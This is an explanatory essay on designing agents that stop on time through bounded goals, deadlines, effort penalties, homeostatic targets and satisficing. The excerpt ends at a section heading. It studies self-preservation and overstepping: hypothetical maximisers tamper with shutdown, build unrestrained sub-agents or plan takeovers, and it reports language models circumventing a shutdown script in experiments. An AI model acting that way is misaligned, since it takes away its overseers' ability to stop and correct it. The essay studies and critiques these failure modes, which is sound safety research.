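# Agents that stop on time: bounded and non-maximising goals as alternatives to pure utility maximisation

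## Why a pure maximiser does not stop

An artificial agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some goal. Much of the theory of such agents comes from economics, and it assumes that an agent picks whichever action promises the best result on average. If its goal is open-ended, an agent of this kind hardly ever has a reason to stop. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that would let an agent stop by a set hour, or once its task is done, without anyone having to force it. Some designs give the agent a goal that it can meet in full, or one that expires. Others give it a decision rule that accepts less than the best result.

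### The arithmetic of carrying on

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher by the agent's goal. Since an agent seldom knows what an action will lead to, the theory adds a probability for each outcome. The expected utility of an action $a$ is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes $o$:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

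An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest $EU$.

Suppose an agent mines gold, and its utility is one point for every tonne it ever produces. It has produced 100 tonnes so far. If it stops tonight, its utility is 100 for certain. If it continues until tomorrow, it has a 90% chance of producing 10 more tonnes and a 10% chance of a breakdown that yields nothing, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 100 = 109, and it continues. Tomorrow it makes the same comparison and gets the same answer, because the gold it has already produced counts equally towards both options, so stopping is never the better choice, however much it has produced.

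The gold-mining agent comes from Tim Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence*, an undated essay that he was quoting by June 2009. In the essay, the agent reduces the whole planet to rubble in search of gold atoms and strongly resists being switched off, since shutdown would slow production. The resistance follows from the same calculation. Suppose the operators plan to unplug the agent tonight, and it expects to mine another 1,000 tonnes if it keeps running. Tampering with the plug would reduce its output by 5 tonnes and has only a 1% chance of working. If the agent leaves the plug alone, its expected total is 100 tonnes. Tampering raises that to 0.01 × 1,095 + 0.99 × 95 = 105 tonnes. The agent therefore tampers, and it would do so at any chance of success above 0.5%.

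Tyler defines the maximiser as a loop in which the agent considers its possible actions, computes their consequences, rates the outcomes, performs the best action and starts again. The loop has no built-in end, so the agent stops only if "stop" is one of the available actions and gets the highest score, or if the designer has replaced the loop with something else.

### How far the argument reaches

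Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the general case in 2008 with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Omohundro (2016) summarised the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. If being off means playing no chess, an agent with that goal should try to stay on. He holds that the same logic applies to "almost any simple goal". In a longer version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that such a system also has reason to copy itself or build proxy agents that promote its goal, because losing any one copy then matters less.

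Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent that places no final value on its own survival may still have an instrumental reason to survive, because it can do more for its goal if it is around. He adds the condition that the goal "extends some way into the future". Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, add that the agent must predict that the world would contain less of what it values if the agent were gone. A paperclip-making agent that expected an equally good replacement would not have this reason to survive. The paper's main results concern seizing resources, although it is often cited as the mathematics behind Omohundro's thesis. It gives little direct support for claims about stopping, because its model stipulates that every strategy ends with a halt action.

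In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that we can't conclude an agent will pursue survival just because survival would serve one of its goals. The agent may have other final goals, such as respect for what people want, that count against staying on. This seems right, but it narrows the claim that agents will pursue survival without refuting it, since the gold-mining agent has no other goals to weigh. The term "pure maximiser" is best kept for agents like that one, which maximise the expectation of an open-ended utility function containing nothing that counts against continuing.

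Whether current AI systems resemble such an agent is a separate question. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 circumvented the script between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut that to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4, which needed much stronger wording to reach 2%. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. These results, from 2025 models, fit an agent trying to finish its task under an ambiguous instruction at least as well as they fit one computing expected utilities.

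### By the clock, on completion, on request

A designer might want an agent to stop at a set time (say, midnight on Friday), when its task is complete (say, once it has delivered 100 tonnes), or whenever a person tells it to. Tyler regards these as closely related problems with very similar solutions. This seems at least partly right, since a maximiser will stop in each case only if stopping at that moment scores higher than continuing.

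The designer sets a deadline or defines a finished task in advance, but a shutdown request comes from a person, at a time the agent does not choose but may be able to influence. The agent could hide its mistakes to avoid a request, or misbehave on purpose to prompt one. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, therefore wants the agent to obey a shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent whose actions are about to lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

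The designs examined from here on aim at timed stopping, which means that the agent stops by a set time or once the task is done, without being forced. This is a more modest achievement than obeying requests to stop, and it does not guarantee obedience. An agent that reliably halts on Friday may still resist anyone who tries to halt it on Wednesday, because until the deadline it has all the gold miner's reasons to keep working. Obedience does not guarantee timed stopping either, since an agent that obeys every stop command will run indefinitely if nobody gives one.

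### Five ways of not being a pure maximiser

A designer can depart from the pure maximiser in at least five places, and several of the departures leave the maximising intact.

| What changes | The gold-mining agent afterwards | Does it still maximise? |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on utility | One point per tonne up to 100 tonnes, nothing beyond | Yes |
| The decision rule | Accepts any plan with an expected yield of at least 100 tonnes | No |
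| The horizon | Counts only gold produced before midnight on Friday | Yes |
| The final goal | Values only its own shutdown, and mines gold to earn it | Yes |
| Gaps in its preferences | Prefers more gold to less in runs of equal length, with no preference between runs of different lengths | Only among runs of equal length |

Putting a ceiling on a maximiser's goal does not necessarily make it stop. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still check them again to raise the probability that there are 32 and that all meet the specification. It will keep checking for as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on training agents by reward, similarly observes that flattening a utility function at high rewards does not discourage an agent from maximising it. The paper suggests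 a function that falls once the agent has collected enough.

Bostrom's argument requires that the agent's goal reach into the future, and a time limit on the goal is meant to remove that condition. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) includes the same condition when it says that maximisers avoid shutdown for a wide range of "time unbounded" utility functions.

Omohundro noticed that his argument fails for an agent whose goal is to turn itself off, but he dismissed such goals as "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes deliberately giving an AI this goal. In one version, shutdown is the primary goal, and the agent does useful work when it cannot get itself shut down. In another, the operators promise to shut the agent down if it does a reasonable job.

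Expected utility theory puts every outcome on a single scale, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they tie. Preferences have a gap when neither is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that can't be compared on a single scale among four major challenges to the claim that the theory describes all rational preferences. A designer can use such a gap by giving the agent no ranking between a short run and a long one.

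### Is a better utility function enough?

Tyler's essay replies to a 2008 talk, *AI and the Future of Human Morality*, in which Omohundro described a chess-playing agent that he had at first thought trivially safe. The agent runs on particular hardware for one year, plays the world champion and turns itself off, and its utility function treats any failure to turn off as terrible. Carl Shulman, who was discussing these questions with Omohundro at the time, found a flaw. Just before switching off, the agent cannot be certain that the year is over or that its opponent was really the world champion. If shutting down by mistake is bad enough, even a tiny doubt justifies one more investigation, and Omohundro saw no obvious limit to the resources that investigating might consume.

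For example, suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that its work is done. It would lose 10,000 points by shutting down mistakenly and 1 point by checking again. The expected loss from switching off now is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 points, so the agent checks. If a mistaken shutdown lost it only 100 points, the expected loss would be 0.1 points and it would switch off. Tyler's reply is essentially that designers can change the 10,000, because they choose the utility of being off. He would have them keep that utility equal at every moment to the expected utility of staying on.

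This answers the part of Shulman's objection that concerns the size of the loss. But it gives the agent no reason either to resist shutdown or to bring it about, so something else would have to make it stop at the set hour. Tyler also explicitly assumes that engineers will be able to install any utility function they like.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of interruptible AI, reports a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility scale cannot express the rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never permissible. The penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. A designer who wants the agent to stop by a set date may accept a weaker rule.

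Others see the danger in maximising itself and would change the decision rule. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) argues that a designer's stated objective is usually somewhat wrong, and that an agent maximising it will find the places where it is wrong. The paper's agents instead aim to bring an expected total within a target range, then choose among the ways of doing so based on performance and safety. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further, arguing that agents don't have to behave like expected utility maximisers to be rational or to work in practice. It favours AI tools whose preferences are coherent within a limited context, but not necessarily across all contexts.

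In his AGI-08 talk (2008), Omohundro argues against such proposals that any agent that does not maximise utility can be exploited. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who burns fuel going round in circles. He expects a self-improving system to remove such faults from itself, which would make a non-maximising rule temporary. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that does not expect to be exploited loses little by leaving some incoherence uncorrected.

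If engineers can write and install exactly the utility function they intend, as Tyler assumes, a maximiser will stop on time because doing so maximises its utility. If some error always gets through, stronger optimisation makes that error more damaging, which is a reason to use a weaker rule than maximisation even when the goal already includes a stopping time.

### Four tests

An agent can stop on schedule and still be badly designed. Tyler's essay identifies most of the ways this can happen, and these lead to four questions to ask about each proposal.

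1. **Does it stop in time?** Stalling counts as failure. *SurvAIval* (2026), a recent test of self-preservation in AI agents, lists delay as a form of it, alongside open argument, covert deception and direct interference with the shutdown mechanism.

2. **Does it leave anything running?** Tyler pictures operators who switch a machine off and then face "an army of its minions and hired help", all still at work on the original task. What exactly has to be off is a hard problem in its own right.

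3. **Does it do harm before stopping?** A gold miner with a Friday deadline has every reason to dig faster. Tyler also notes that an agent whose utility ignores everything after 2100 will not properly protect the years beyond from its waste, and that one determined to stay off might destroy itself with a nuclear bomb.

4. **Is it still useful?** A machine that never starts passes the other three tests. Thorstad complains that some existing proposals impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance. Tyler sees the pressure from the other side: the more useful an agent is, the stronger its owners' motive not to turn it off.

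## Goals with a ceiling

Tyler's gold-mining agent always has more to gain because its utility has no upper limit, so an obvious fix is to set one. A utility function is bounded above if there is some number $M$ such that $U(o) \le M$ for every outcome $o$. The size of $M$ doesn't matter, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the agent's choices unchanged. If utility also has a lowest value, it is convenient to score the worst outcome 0 and the best 1.

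A ceiling makes the agent stop only if the agent can reach it, so the designer needs a goal that the agent can finish. Suppose the miner's utility for $n$ tonnes is $n/(n+100)$. It gets 0.5 for 100 tonnes, 0.9 for 900 and 0.99 for 9,900. Each extra tonne adds some utility but the total never reaches 1, so the agent digs forever.

### The broomstick and the cauldron

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls a goal with a ceiling a task. The entry *Task (AI goal)* in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within a limited region of space and time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because more effort always yields more paperclips.

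Filling a cauldron looks like one. The example comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse, as a sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it fetches water until the workshop floods. Arbital supposes that Mickey also set a deadline of 1pm, and that the broomstick maximises the expectation of this function:

$$U_{cauldron}(o)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the cauldron is at least 90\% full by 1pm}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

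The workshop floods even though the goal concerns one small object, nothing after 1pm counts, and no outcome scores more than 1. This happens because of Cromwell's rule, the principle in probability theory that a reasoner should never give a claim about the world a probability of exactly 0 or 1, since no evidence could then change its mind. Even if the cauldron looks full, the broomstick can't be certain that it is, because its camera could be faulty or its memory corrupted.

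Since the utility is always 1 or 0, the expected utility of an action is simply the probability that the cauldron ends up full:

$$EU(a) = 1 \cdot P(\text{full} \mid a) + 0 \cdot P(\text{not full} \mid a) = P(\text{full} \mid a)$$

The ceiling on utility has become a ceiling on probability, which the agent can approach but not reach. If another bucket lifts the probability from 0.9990 to 0.9991, pouring it adds 0.0001 of expected utility, while stopping adds nothing. So the broomstick pours, then faces the same choice with a slightly smaller gain.

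In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky points out that besides adding water, the broomstick can raise the probability that the cauldron is full by building other agents to keep it full in case something happens to the broomstick. According to Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an agent will use up all the energy in the universe if for every prospect there is a better one that takes one more unit of energy.

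Yudkowsky blames the flood on two faults. The broomstick's utility function omits things Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor, and no finite amount of effort counts as enough. A penalty for flooding would fix the first fault, but the broomstick would then stop pouring at the brim and put its effort into extra cameras or a guard on the door. Arbital's remedy is to let the broomstick accept any plan with a 95% chance of success, which changes the decision rule but not the goal.

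### What the deadline does

Without a deadline, the broomstick would keep raising the probability for as long as it had the means. The 1pm deadline limits only the time available, so an agent that can do a great deal of damage in an hour still has an incentive to use the full hour.

After 1pm, nothing the broomstick does can change whether the cauldron was full in time. If it assigns a probability of 0.9995 to the cauldron having been full in time, every action, including idling, has an expected utility of 0.9995. Its next move then depends on some detail of its programming, such as which action comes first in a list. As Arbital notes, nothing yet forbids the broomstick from destroying the world after 1pm. It has no reason to do so, but it also has no reason to stop any helpers it built at 12:50 that are still pouring.

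An indifferent agent therefore may not stop. A designer could add a rule that the agent does nothing whenever its options tie, but the rule applies only when the tie is exact, and any doubt about whether the clock is right will break the tie.

### A price on effort

In Bostrom's example, the agent keeps recounting its 32 paperclips only if the extra tests have no relevant downside for it. This suggests penalising the agent for effort. A small penalty would break the ties after 1pm in favour of idling, and it could end the pouring earlier.

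Suppose that filling the cauldron takes ten buckets, after which the broomstick is 99.9% sure that it is full, and that each further bucket removes a tenth of the remaining doubt. The first extra bucket is then worth 0.0001, the next 0.00009, and so on. If every bucket costs $c$, the broomstick stops after $n$ extra buckets, where $n$ is the smallest number for which

$$0.0001 \times 0.9^{\,n} \le c$$

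| Price per bucket | What the broomstick does |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never starts, since ten buckets would cost 2 and gain at most 1 |
| 0.001 | Fills the cauldron and stops at once |
| 0.00001 | Pours 22 extra buckets |
| 0.000000001 | Pours 110 extra buckets |

Any penalty per bucket from 0.0001 to just under 0.1 gives exactly the behaviour Mickey wanted, and even one far below that range causes only a puddle. The designer therefore doesn't need to set the penalty precisely, but still has to know roughly how much doubt will remain and how fast effort removes it. If a single low-effort action, such as diverting a river, removes more doubt than a hundred buckets, a penalty per bucket will not prevent it.

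Delegation is a worse problem. Suppose enchanting a second broomstick takes as much effort as carrying two buckets, and the second broomstick's own work isn't penalised. The first broomstick incurs a penalty of $10c$ if it does the job itself, but only $2c$ if it delegates. Delegating also fills the cauldron higher and with more certainty, so it scores higher at every value of $c$ in the table. Even at $c = 0.2$, which was supposed to keep the broomstick idle, delegating scores about 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the second broomstick then pours without limit.

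A commenter on Roland Pihlakas's *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* gives a similar example about software. An AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action mildly unpleasant, so it won't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty. But it can rent server time, copy its own code without the laziness, and leave the copy to work on the last fraction of a per cent of certainty. Pihlakas grants that this could happen but argues that it would still count against the agent, because the main agent should be responsible for whatever its sub-agents do.

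That seems the right specification, but it requires a penalty on everything the agent sets in motion, and the designer has to define what that includes. The penalty also has to cover work inside the agent. Arbital gives the example of a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible", which would be open-ended whatever the main goal was.

The designer could instead penalise changes to the world, so that water on the floor lowers the robot's score no matter who poured it. Yudkowsky's version in the MIRI talk gives the robot $1 - \text{Impact}$ for a full cauldron and $0 - \text{Impact}$ for an empty one. He then shows that impact is hard to measure. An agent that tries to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible might make sure that the patient still dies, to keep the death statistics the same. A maximiser would also work as hard to lower its impact score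 as it had to raise the probability of a full cauldron, and Arbital warns that this optimisation would tend to expose any subtle flaw in the measure.

### A target that can be overshot

The broomstick's utility function gives a flooded workshop the same score as a neatly filled cauldron. Living things mostly have goals that can be overshot. In homeostasis, for example, an organism keeps a quantity such as body temperature near a set point, and too much or too little harms it.

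*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes how Keramati and Gutkin turned this into a reward for learning agents. The drive $D$ measures how far the agent's internal state is from its set point, and the reward at each step is proportional to the fall in drive:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Without discounting, the rewards up to time $T$ add up to $\beta(D_0 - D_T)$. The agent's total reward therefore can't exceed $\beta D_0$, which it gets by reaching the set point, and moving away and coming back adds nothing to the total.

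Pihlakas wants AI systems to have several such goals at once. For quantities $x_i$ with set points $x_i^*$ and weights $w_i$, the utility is

$$U = -\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_i^*)^2$$

For a single cauldron with a set point of 100 litres and a weight of 1, exactly 100 litres scores 0 and 105 litres scores −25. Pouring past 100 litres lowers the score, so the broomstick has a reason to stop. Pihlakas expects an agent that has met all its targets to be content to sit idle.

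The designer must choose whether the agent should also undo an excess. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) distinguishes a penalty for deviation in either direction from a penalty for shortfall alone, and notes that a sated animal doesn't try to return to the edge of hunger. With the two-sided penalty, the broomstick bails out five extra litres if someone else pours them in. With a penalty for shortfall alone, it leaves them there, but overfilling is no longer penalised, so the flood returns.

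In either version, the broomstick is still unsure of its measurement. Suppose its best estimate is exactly 100 litres, but its gauge has a typical error (a standard deviation) of half a litre. The expected loss is the square of that error, 0.25. A second, independent reading of the same quality lets the broomstick correct the level, which halves the expected loss to 0.125. After $n$ readings the expected loss is $0.25/n$, which never reaches zero, so another check and small correction always gain something. Using a target range instead of a point reduces this gain but does not eliminate it, because there is always some chance that the true level lies outside the range.

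Pihlakas answers that an agent with several needs has a reason to limit its effort on each one, because while it takes a tenth reading, some other quantity drifts. The commenter with the lazy AI was not persuaded, since the agent can attend to its other needs while a copy of it builds the fortress. The argument does seem to work for an agent that can't delegate, although language models that Pihlakas and colleagues tested often stopped keeping to such targets over long runs.

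The squared penalty has a ceiling but no floor. An empty cauldron scores −10,000, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody empties it overnight is an expected loss of 10. That is forty times the loss from the uncertain gauge, and it gives the agent a strong reason to post a guard. Capping the loss as well as the gain would weaken that reason.

A homeostatic goal also doesn't end. Water evaporates, so the broomstick has to keep topping it up. Pihlakas acknowledges that such goals can be bounded at any one moment but unbounded over time, just as a person's need for novelty is satisfied today and returns tomorrow. The agent is idle between bouts of work, but if it expects the level to drift while it is off, it has a reason to stay on. Pihlakas suggests that nobody needs the paperclip count to stay at 100 once people have collected the clips. But the set point doesn't specify when upkeep ends,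 so the designer must add that separately.

### Reaching the ceiling and shutting down

A more direct idea is to give the agent a bounded utility function and have it shut down automatically when it reaches the upper bound. A participant called Dorikka suggested this in *The Friendly AI Game*, a forum thread where people proposed utility functions for others to break. The agent would get an easy goal, such as depositing 100 dollars in a particular bank account.

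According to one reply, an agent that can make the deposit with 99.9% probability by ordinary means might still add another 0.099% with nanotechnology, or by starting a nuclear war to distract anyone who might interfere. Dorikka answered that hacking one bank after another would be quicker and surer than a war. If two attempts fail independently, the second raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.9999%, which supports Dorikka's answer because it leaves very little for a war to add. But no number of attempts would remove some doubts, such as whether the account is the right one.

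Another participant described a scenario in which the agent stops just short of its limit, builds a second AI to prevent any later loss of utility, collects the last of its utility and shuts down. The second AI then takes over the universe as a precaution. In more ordinary failure scenarios, the agent raises the 100 dollars by taking out a ruinous loan or signing contracts to dispose of toxic waste, and its owner has to honour these commitments after it has switched off.

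Dorikka proposed securing the shutdown by assigning it infinite utility once the goal was complete, but that would remove the ceiling on the agent's utility. Any plan with some chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected utility, so the agent could no longer rank a careful plan above a reckless one. A finite reward for being off avoids this problem, though Shulman's objection to the chess-playing agent still applies if the reward depends heavily on whether the goal was met.

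### Less to gain from extreme plans

Despite these failures, a ceiling changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose the gold miner has 100 tonnes and considers a plan to seize the world's mines, with a 1% chance of yielding a million tonnes and a 99% chance of losing everything. Without a ceiling, the plan is worth 10,000 tonnes in expectation, so the miner goes ahead. With a ceiling, its utility is 1 if it has at least 100 tonnes and 0 otherwise. If it is 99.9% sure that it has them, the plan has an expected utility of 0.01, compared with 0.999 for leaving things alone. A takeover would be worth trying only if it succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, and plans that provoke people to fight back are seldom that reliable.

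*Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers might justify the safety of advanced AI, suggests that developers could reward an AI system for good behaviour, for example with control of a large server after some years of work. A system that wanted a large share of the universe might still risk trying to take it, so the paper also considers training systems to have preferences that are easier to satisfy.

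The protection a ceiling gives depends on how easy the task is and how powerful the agent is. An agent with only a 40% chance of success by ordinary means could raise that chance by up to 60 percentage points through drastic action, and even a takeover that works half the time would be an improvement. A sufficiently capable agent might find a takeover that works 99.99% of the time. A designer who relies on a ceiling should therefore choose tasks that the agent can almost certainly complete by harmless means, and keep the agent too weak to seize control reliably.

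## Accepting good enough

The broomstick keeps pouring because it compares every plan with the best one available. A designer could keep its goal the same and let it take any plan that meets a fixed standard. The economist Herbert Simon worked out this way of choosing in the 1950s, because he saw no evidence that people facing complex decisions do the calculations that expected utility theory assumes. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes a person who sets an aspiration level, the standard an option has to reach, and takes the first option that reaches it. Simon soon named this satisficing.

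Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He considers the objection that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. One of his answers is that the seller may never face that choice, because offers arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next.

Satisficing also requires much less thinking. In the middle of a chess game, eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ variations. Simon examined fewer than 100 in each of two test positions by looking for a "good" move instead of the best one. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than sixty years of research and concluded that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the probabilities are known, but can do very well when they are not.

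### A threshold on expected utility

In Simon's basic procedure, the agent looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. An agent that follows Cromwell's rule would never find one, because it assigns every action some chance of failing. The threshold therefore has to take account of probabilities.

A designer could put the threshold on outcomes, scoring satisfactory ones 1 and the rest 0, and have the agent make a satisfactory outcome as likely as possible. Like the original broomstick, this agent maximises a utility function with a ceiling. Allowing utilities that are only close to 0 or 1 doesn't help. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that links this tolerant version of threshold choice to expected utility maximisation.

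An expected-utility satisficer has its threshold $t$ on the expectation instead. It may take any action in the set

$$A_t = \{a : EU(a) \ge t\}$$

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent that scores one point per paperclip and has a threshold of 9 for its expected score. The agent reaches this threshold once it is 90% sure it has built ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It doesn't need to build more or keep counting the ones it has.

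With a threshold of 0.95, the broomstick is allowed to stop after ten buckets. It is then 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, so stopping has an expected utility of 0.999, well above the threshold. The tiny gain from an eleventh bucket kept the maximiser pouring, but this broomstick can ignore it.

The threshold works less well without a ceiling on utility. The gold miner's plan to seize the world's mines fails 99 times in 100, but its expected yield of 10,000 tonnes still passes a threshold of 100. A commenter on Armstrong's post gives a more extreme example, in which an agent with a threshold of 9 can accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips because the expected number is 10. The broomstick can't make this mistake, because its expected utility is its probability of success. A designer who adopts a threshold should therefore keep the ceiling too.

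### The minimum required

A broomstick that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron can also accept one with a 99.999999% chance. It may stop after ten buckets, or it may flood the workshop and post guards at the door, because the rule doesn't rank plans that pass the test.

Armstrong (2015), in *Defining a limited satisficer*, objects that the definition of a satisficer does not require it to make the least effort needed or to disturb the world no more than necessary, though people tend to imagine that it does both. In his example, an agent's utility is the square of the number of paperclips it makes, for any ordinary number, and its threshold is 0.5. Within the next minute, it can press a button that makes one paperclip, which gives a utility of 1 and so meets the threshold.

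An agent that only has to get a button pressed could simply press it, but it could also send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. It could write an enormous Harry Potter fan fiction and get people on Reddit to invent creative ways to have the button pressed. It could rewrite itself as a paperclip maximiser, or as a maximiser of something unrelated that would still have a reason to press the button. All of these plans meet the threshold. A designer who wants the agent to do only the minimum has to define that minimum and build it in.

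Armstrong deliberately gave this agent a bad utility function, which starts to reward human frowns once there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ paperclips. A maximiser would try to exceed that number, but an agent that presses the button and stops will never get near it. A low threshold therefore protects against errors in how the utility function values extreme outcomes, but only if the agent happens to choose a modest plan.

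Simon knew that his procedure might leave several acceptable options. In the house sale, the choice between them depends on the order in which buyers turn up. Simon admitted that we can't predict which of several winning moves a chess player will choose, because we have no theory of which one the player will examine first. For an AI system, the order in which it examines options depends on how its search works.

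One commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* makes the order in which a satisficer considers proposals part of its definition. The satisficer has a utility function $u$, a threshold $u_0$ and a sequence of proposals $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and it takes the first proposal for which $u(x_t) \ge u_0$. For an agent that keeps a room at the right brightness, a good sequence puts adjusting the curtains near the beginning, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that the agent will almost certainly never reach it. This definition is complete, but the agent's safety now depends mostly on the sequence.

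### Turning into a maximiser

The choice of plan matters more if the agent can rewrite its own code. Armstrong's 2011 argument starts from an inequality:

$$E(U \mid \text{an agent maximising } U \text{ exists}) \;\ge\; E(U \mid \text{an agent satisficing } U \text{ exists})$$

An agent's expected utility is higher if it is a maximiser than if it is a satisficer, because a maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that meets its threshold. It could also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser handle the strategy. If rewriting itself is easy, this is simpler.

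The inequality doesn't fully support the post's title. It implies that becoming a maximiser is acceptable whenever staying a satisficer is, but as several commenters pointed out, a satisficer that can already meet its threshold has no reason to want the change. Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might not be enough to meet the threshold, and another participant, BruceyB, gave an example.

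Sally the Satisficer wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns that down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, since it meets her target. Her expectation is therefore

$$\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 9 = 8.5$$

which is too low. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and expect

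$$\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 10 = 9$$

So before the toss, Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser.

The arithmetic is right, but Sally doesn't need to go that far. Raising her threshold to 10 would give her the same expectation. She could also choose a whole strategy before the toss, including the decision to refuse the 9, without rewriting anything. Armstrong infers from the second option that a satisficer that plans in whole strategies already behaves like a maximiser in many situations. It does here because the target of 9 is the highest expectation the show allows, whereas with a target of 8.5 Sally would not have needed to change.

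Satisficing is not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer might choose to replace its own decision rule. It chooses a decision rule as it chooses anything else, by accepting any option that meets its threshold. It may keep its rule for years and then become a maximiser because that was the first acceptable option it found.

The agent can cause trouble without changing itself. In the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Tyler argues that the real problem is that an easy way to satisfice is often to build a maximising "minion" that gathers resources, and the minion may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer is satisfied. The broomstick could enchant a second broomstick with the original goal, be more than 95% sure of a full cauldron, and stop on time, but the second broomstick would still flood the workshop. Armstrong agrees that the agent needs a ban on becoming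 or releasing a maximiser "or something similar", and says this is very tricky to write.

### The quickest plan or the cheapest

An obvious fix is to specify which acceptable plan the agent should take. Tyler says that by "satisficer" he usually means an agent that maximises until it meets some criterion and then stops, and that designers usually want it to get there quickly. Armstrong replies that designers should then say they want speed, and that the agent they have described is a speed maximiser.

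Suppose the broomstick can fill the cauldron in twenty minutes with buckets, in five with a hose, or in ten seconds by bursting the water main. If all three have at least a 95% chance of success, the quickest acceptable plan is to burst the main. Tyler's agent would still stop, because halting is a step in its program and doesn't have to outscore other actions, but the harm would happen before then, while the agent is maximising without restraint.

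The designer also has to word the criterion carefully. If the broomstick is meant to stop once it expects to fill the cauldron, and it is confident of its abilities, it will stop before it has poured anything. The criterion should be that the cauldron is at least 95% likely to end up full if the broomstick stops now.

What about the cheapest plan? The commenter who defined a satisficer by its sequence of proposals writes this version as

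$$\min_x\; n(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(x) \ge u_0$$

where $n(x)$ measures the effort a plan takes and the harm it does to others. If $n$ covers only the agent's own effort, delegation wins again, as it did when each bucket had a price. If $n$ is meant to cover all side effects, the trouble with minimising a flawed measure of impact returns. The commenter suggests that proposals need only get more costly in general, without a strict ranking. This was meant to save computation, but it should also put less pressure on a faulty measure.

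A third suggestion is to forbid the agent from letting its expected utility fall below the threshold after reaching it. Armstrong points out that such an agent would then blind itself or turn itself off, since its estimate can't fall if no new information arrives. A designer who wants the agent to stop on time would want it to turn itself off, but an agent that blinds itself and keeps running could be worse than one that keeps checking.

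*Creating a satisficer* (Armstrong, 2015) tries to build restraint into the design process. In this proposal, one agent designs a satisficer for a goal $u$ but also wants to reduce some other quantity $v$. It doesn't know what $u$ and $v$ are. A second agent, which wants more $v$ and cares very slightly about $u$, can veto the design. The first agent will not propose a satisficer that raises $v$ much, and the second will veto one that lowers it. Because $v$ could be almost anything, the approved satisficer should achieve $u$ and leave nearly everything else unchanged.

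In the comments, Jessica Taylor, who devised the quantilizer (an agent that picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted set of actions), objects that a drastic plan could leave every average unchanged. A satisficer could give a new agent with a randomly chosen goal control of the world, with the odds set so that the chance of more of each thing balances the chance of less. For example, a world overrun with puppies and a world without any would average out to the present number of puppies. Armstrong had argued that removing humanity would show up as a large effect, because it would make other agents' goals easier to achieve. Taylor's example seems to avoid this, because the effects cancel out in expectation.

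### An upper limit on expected utility

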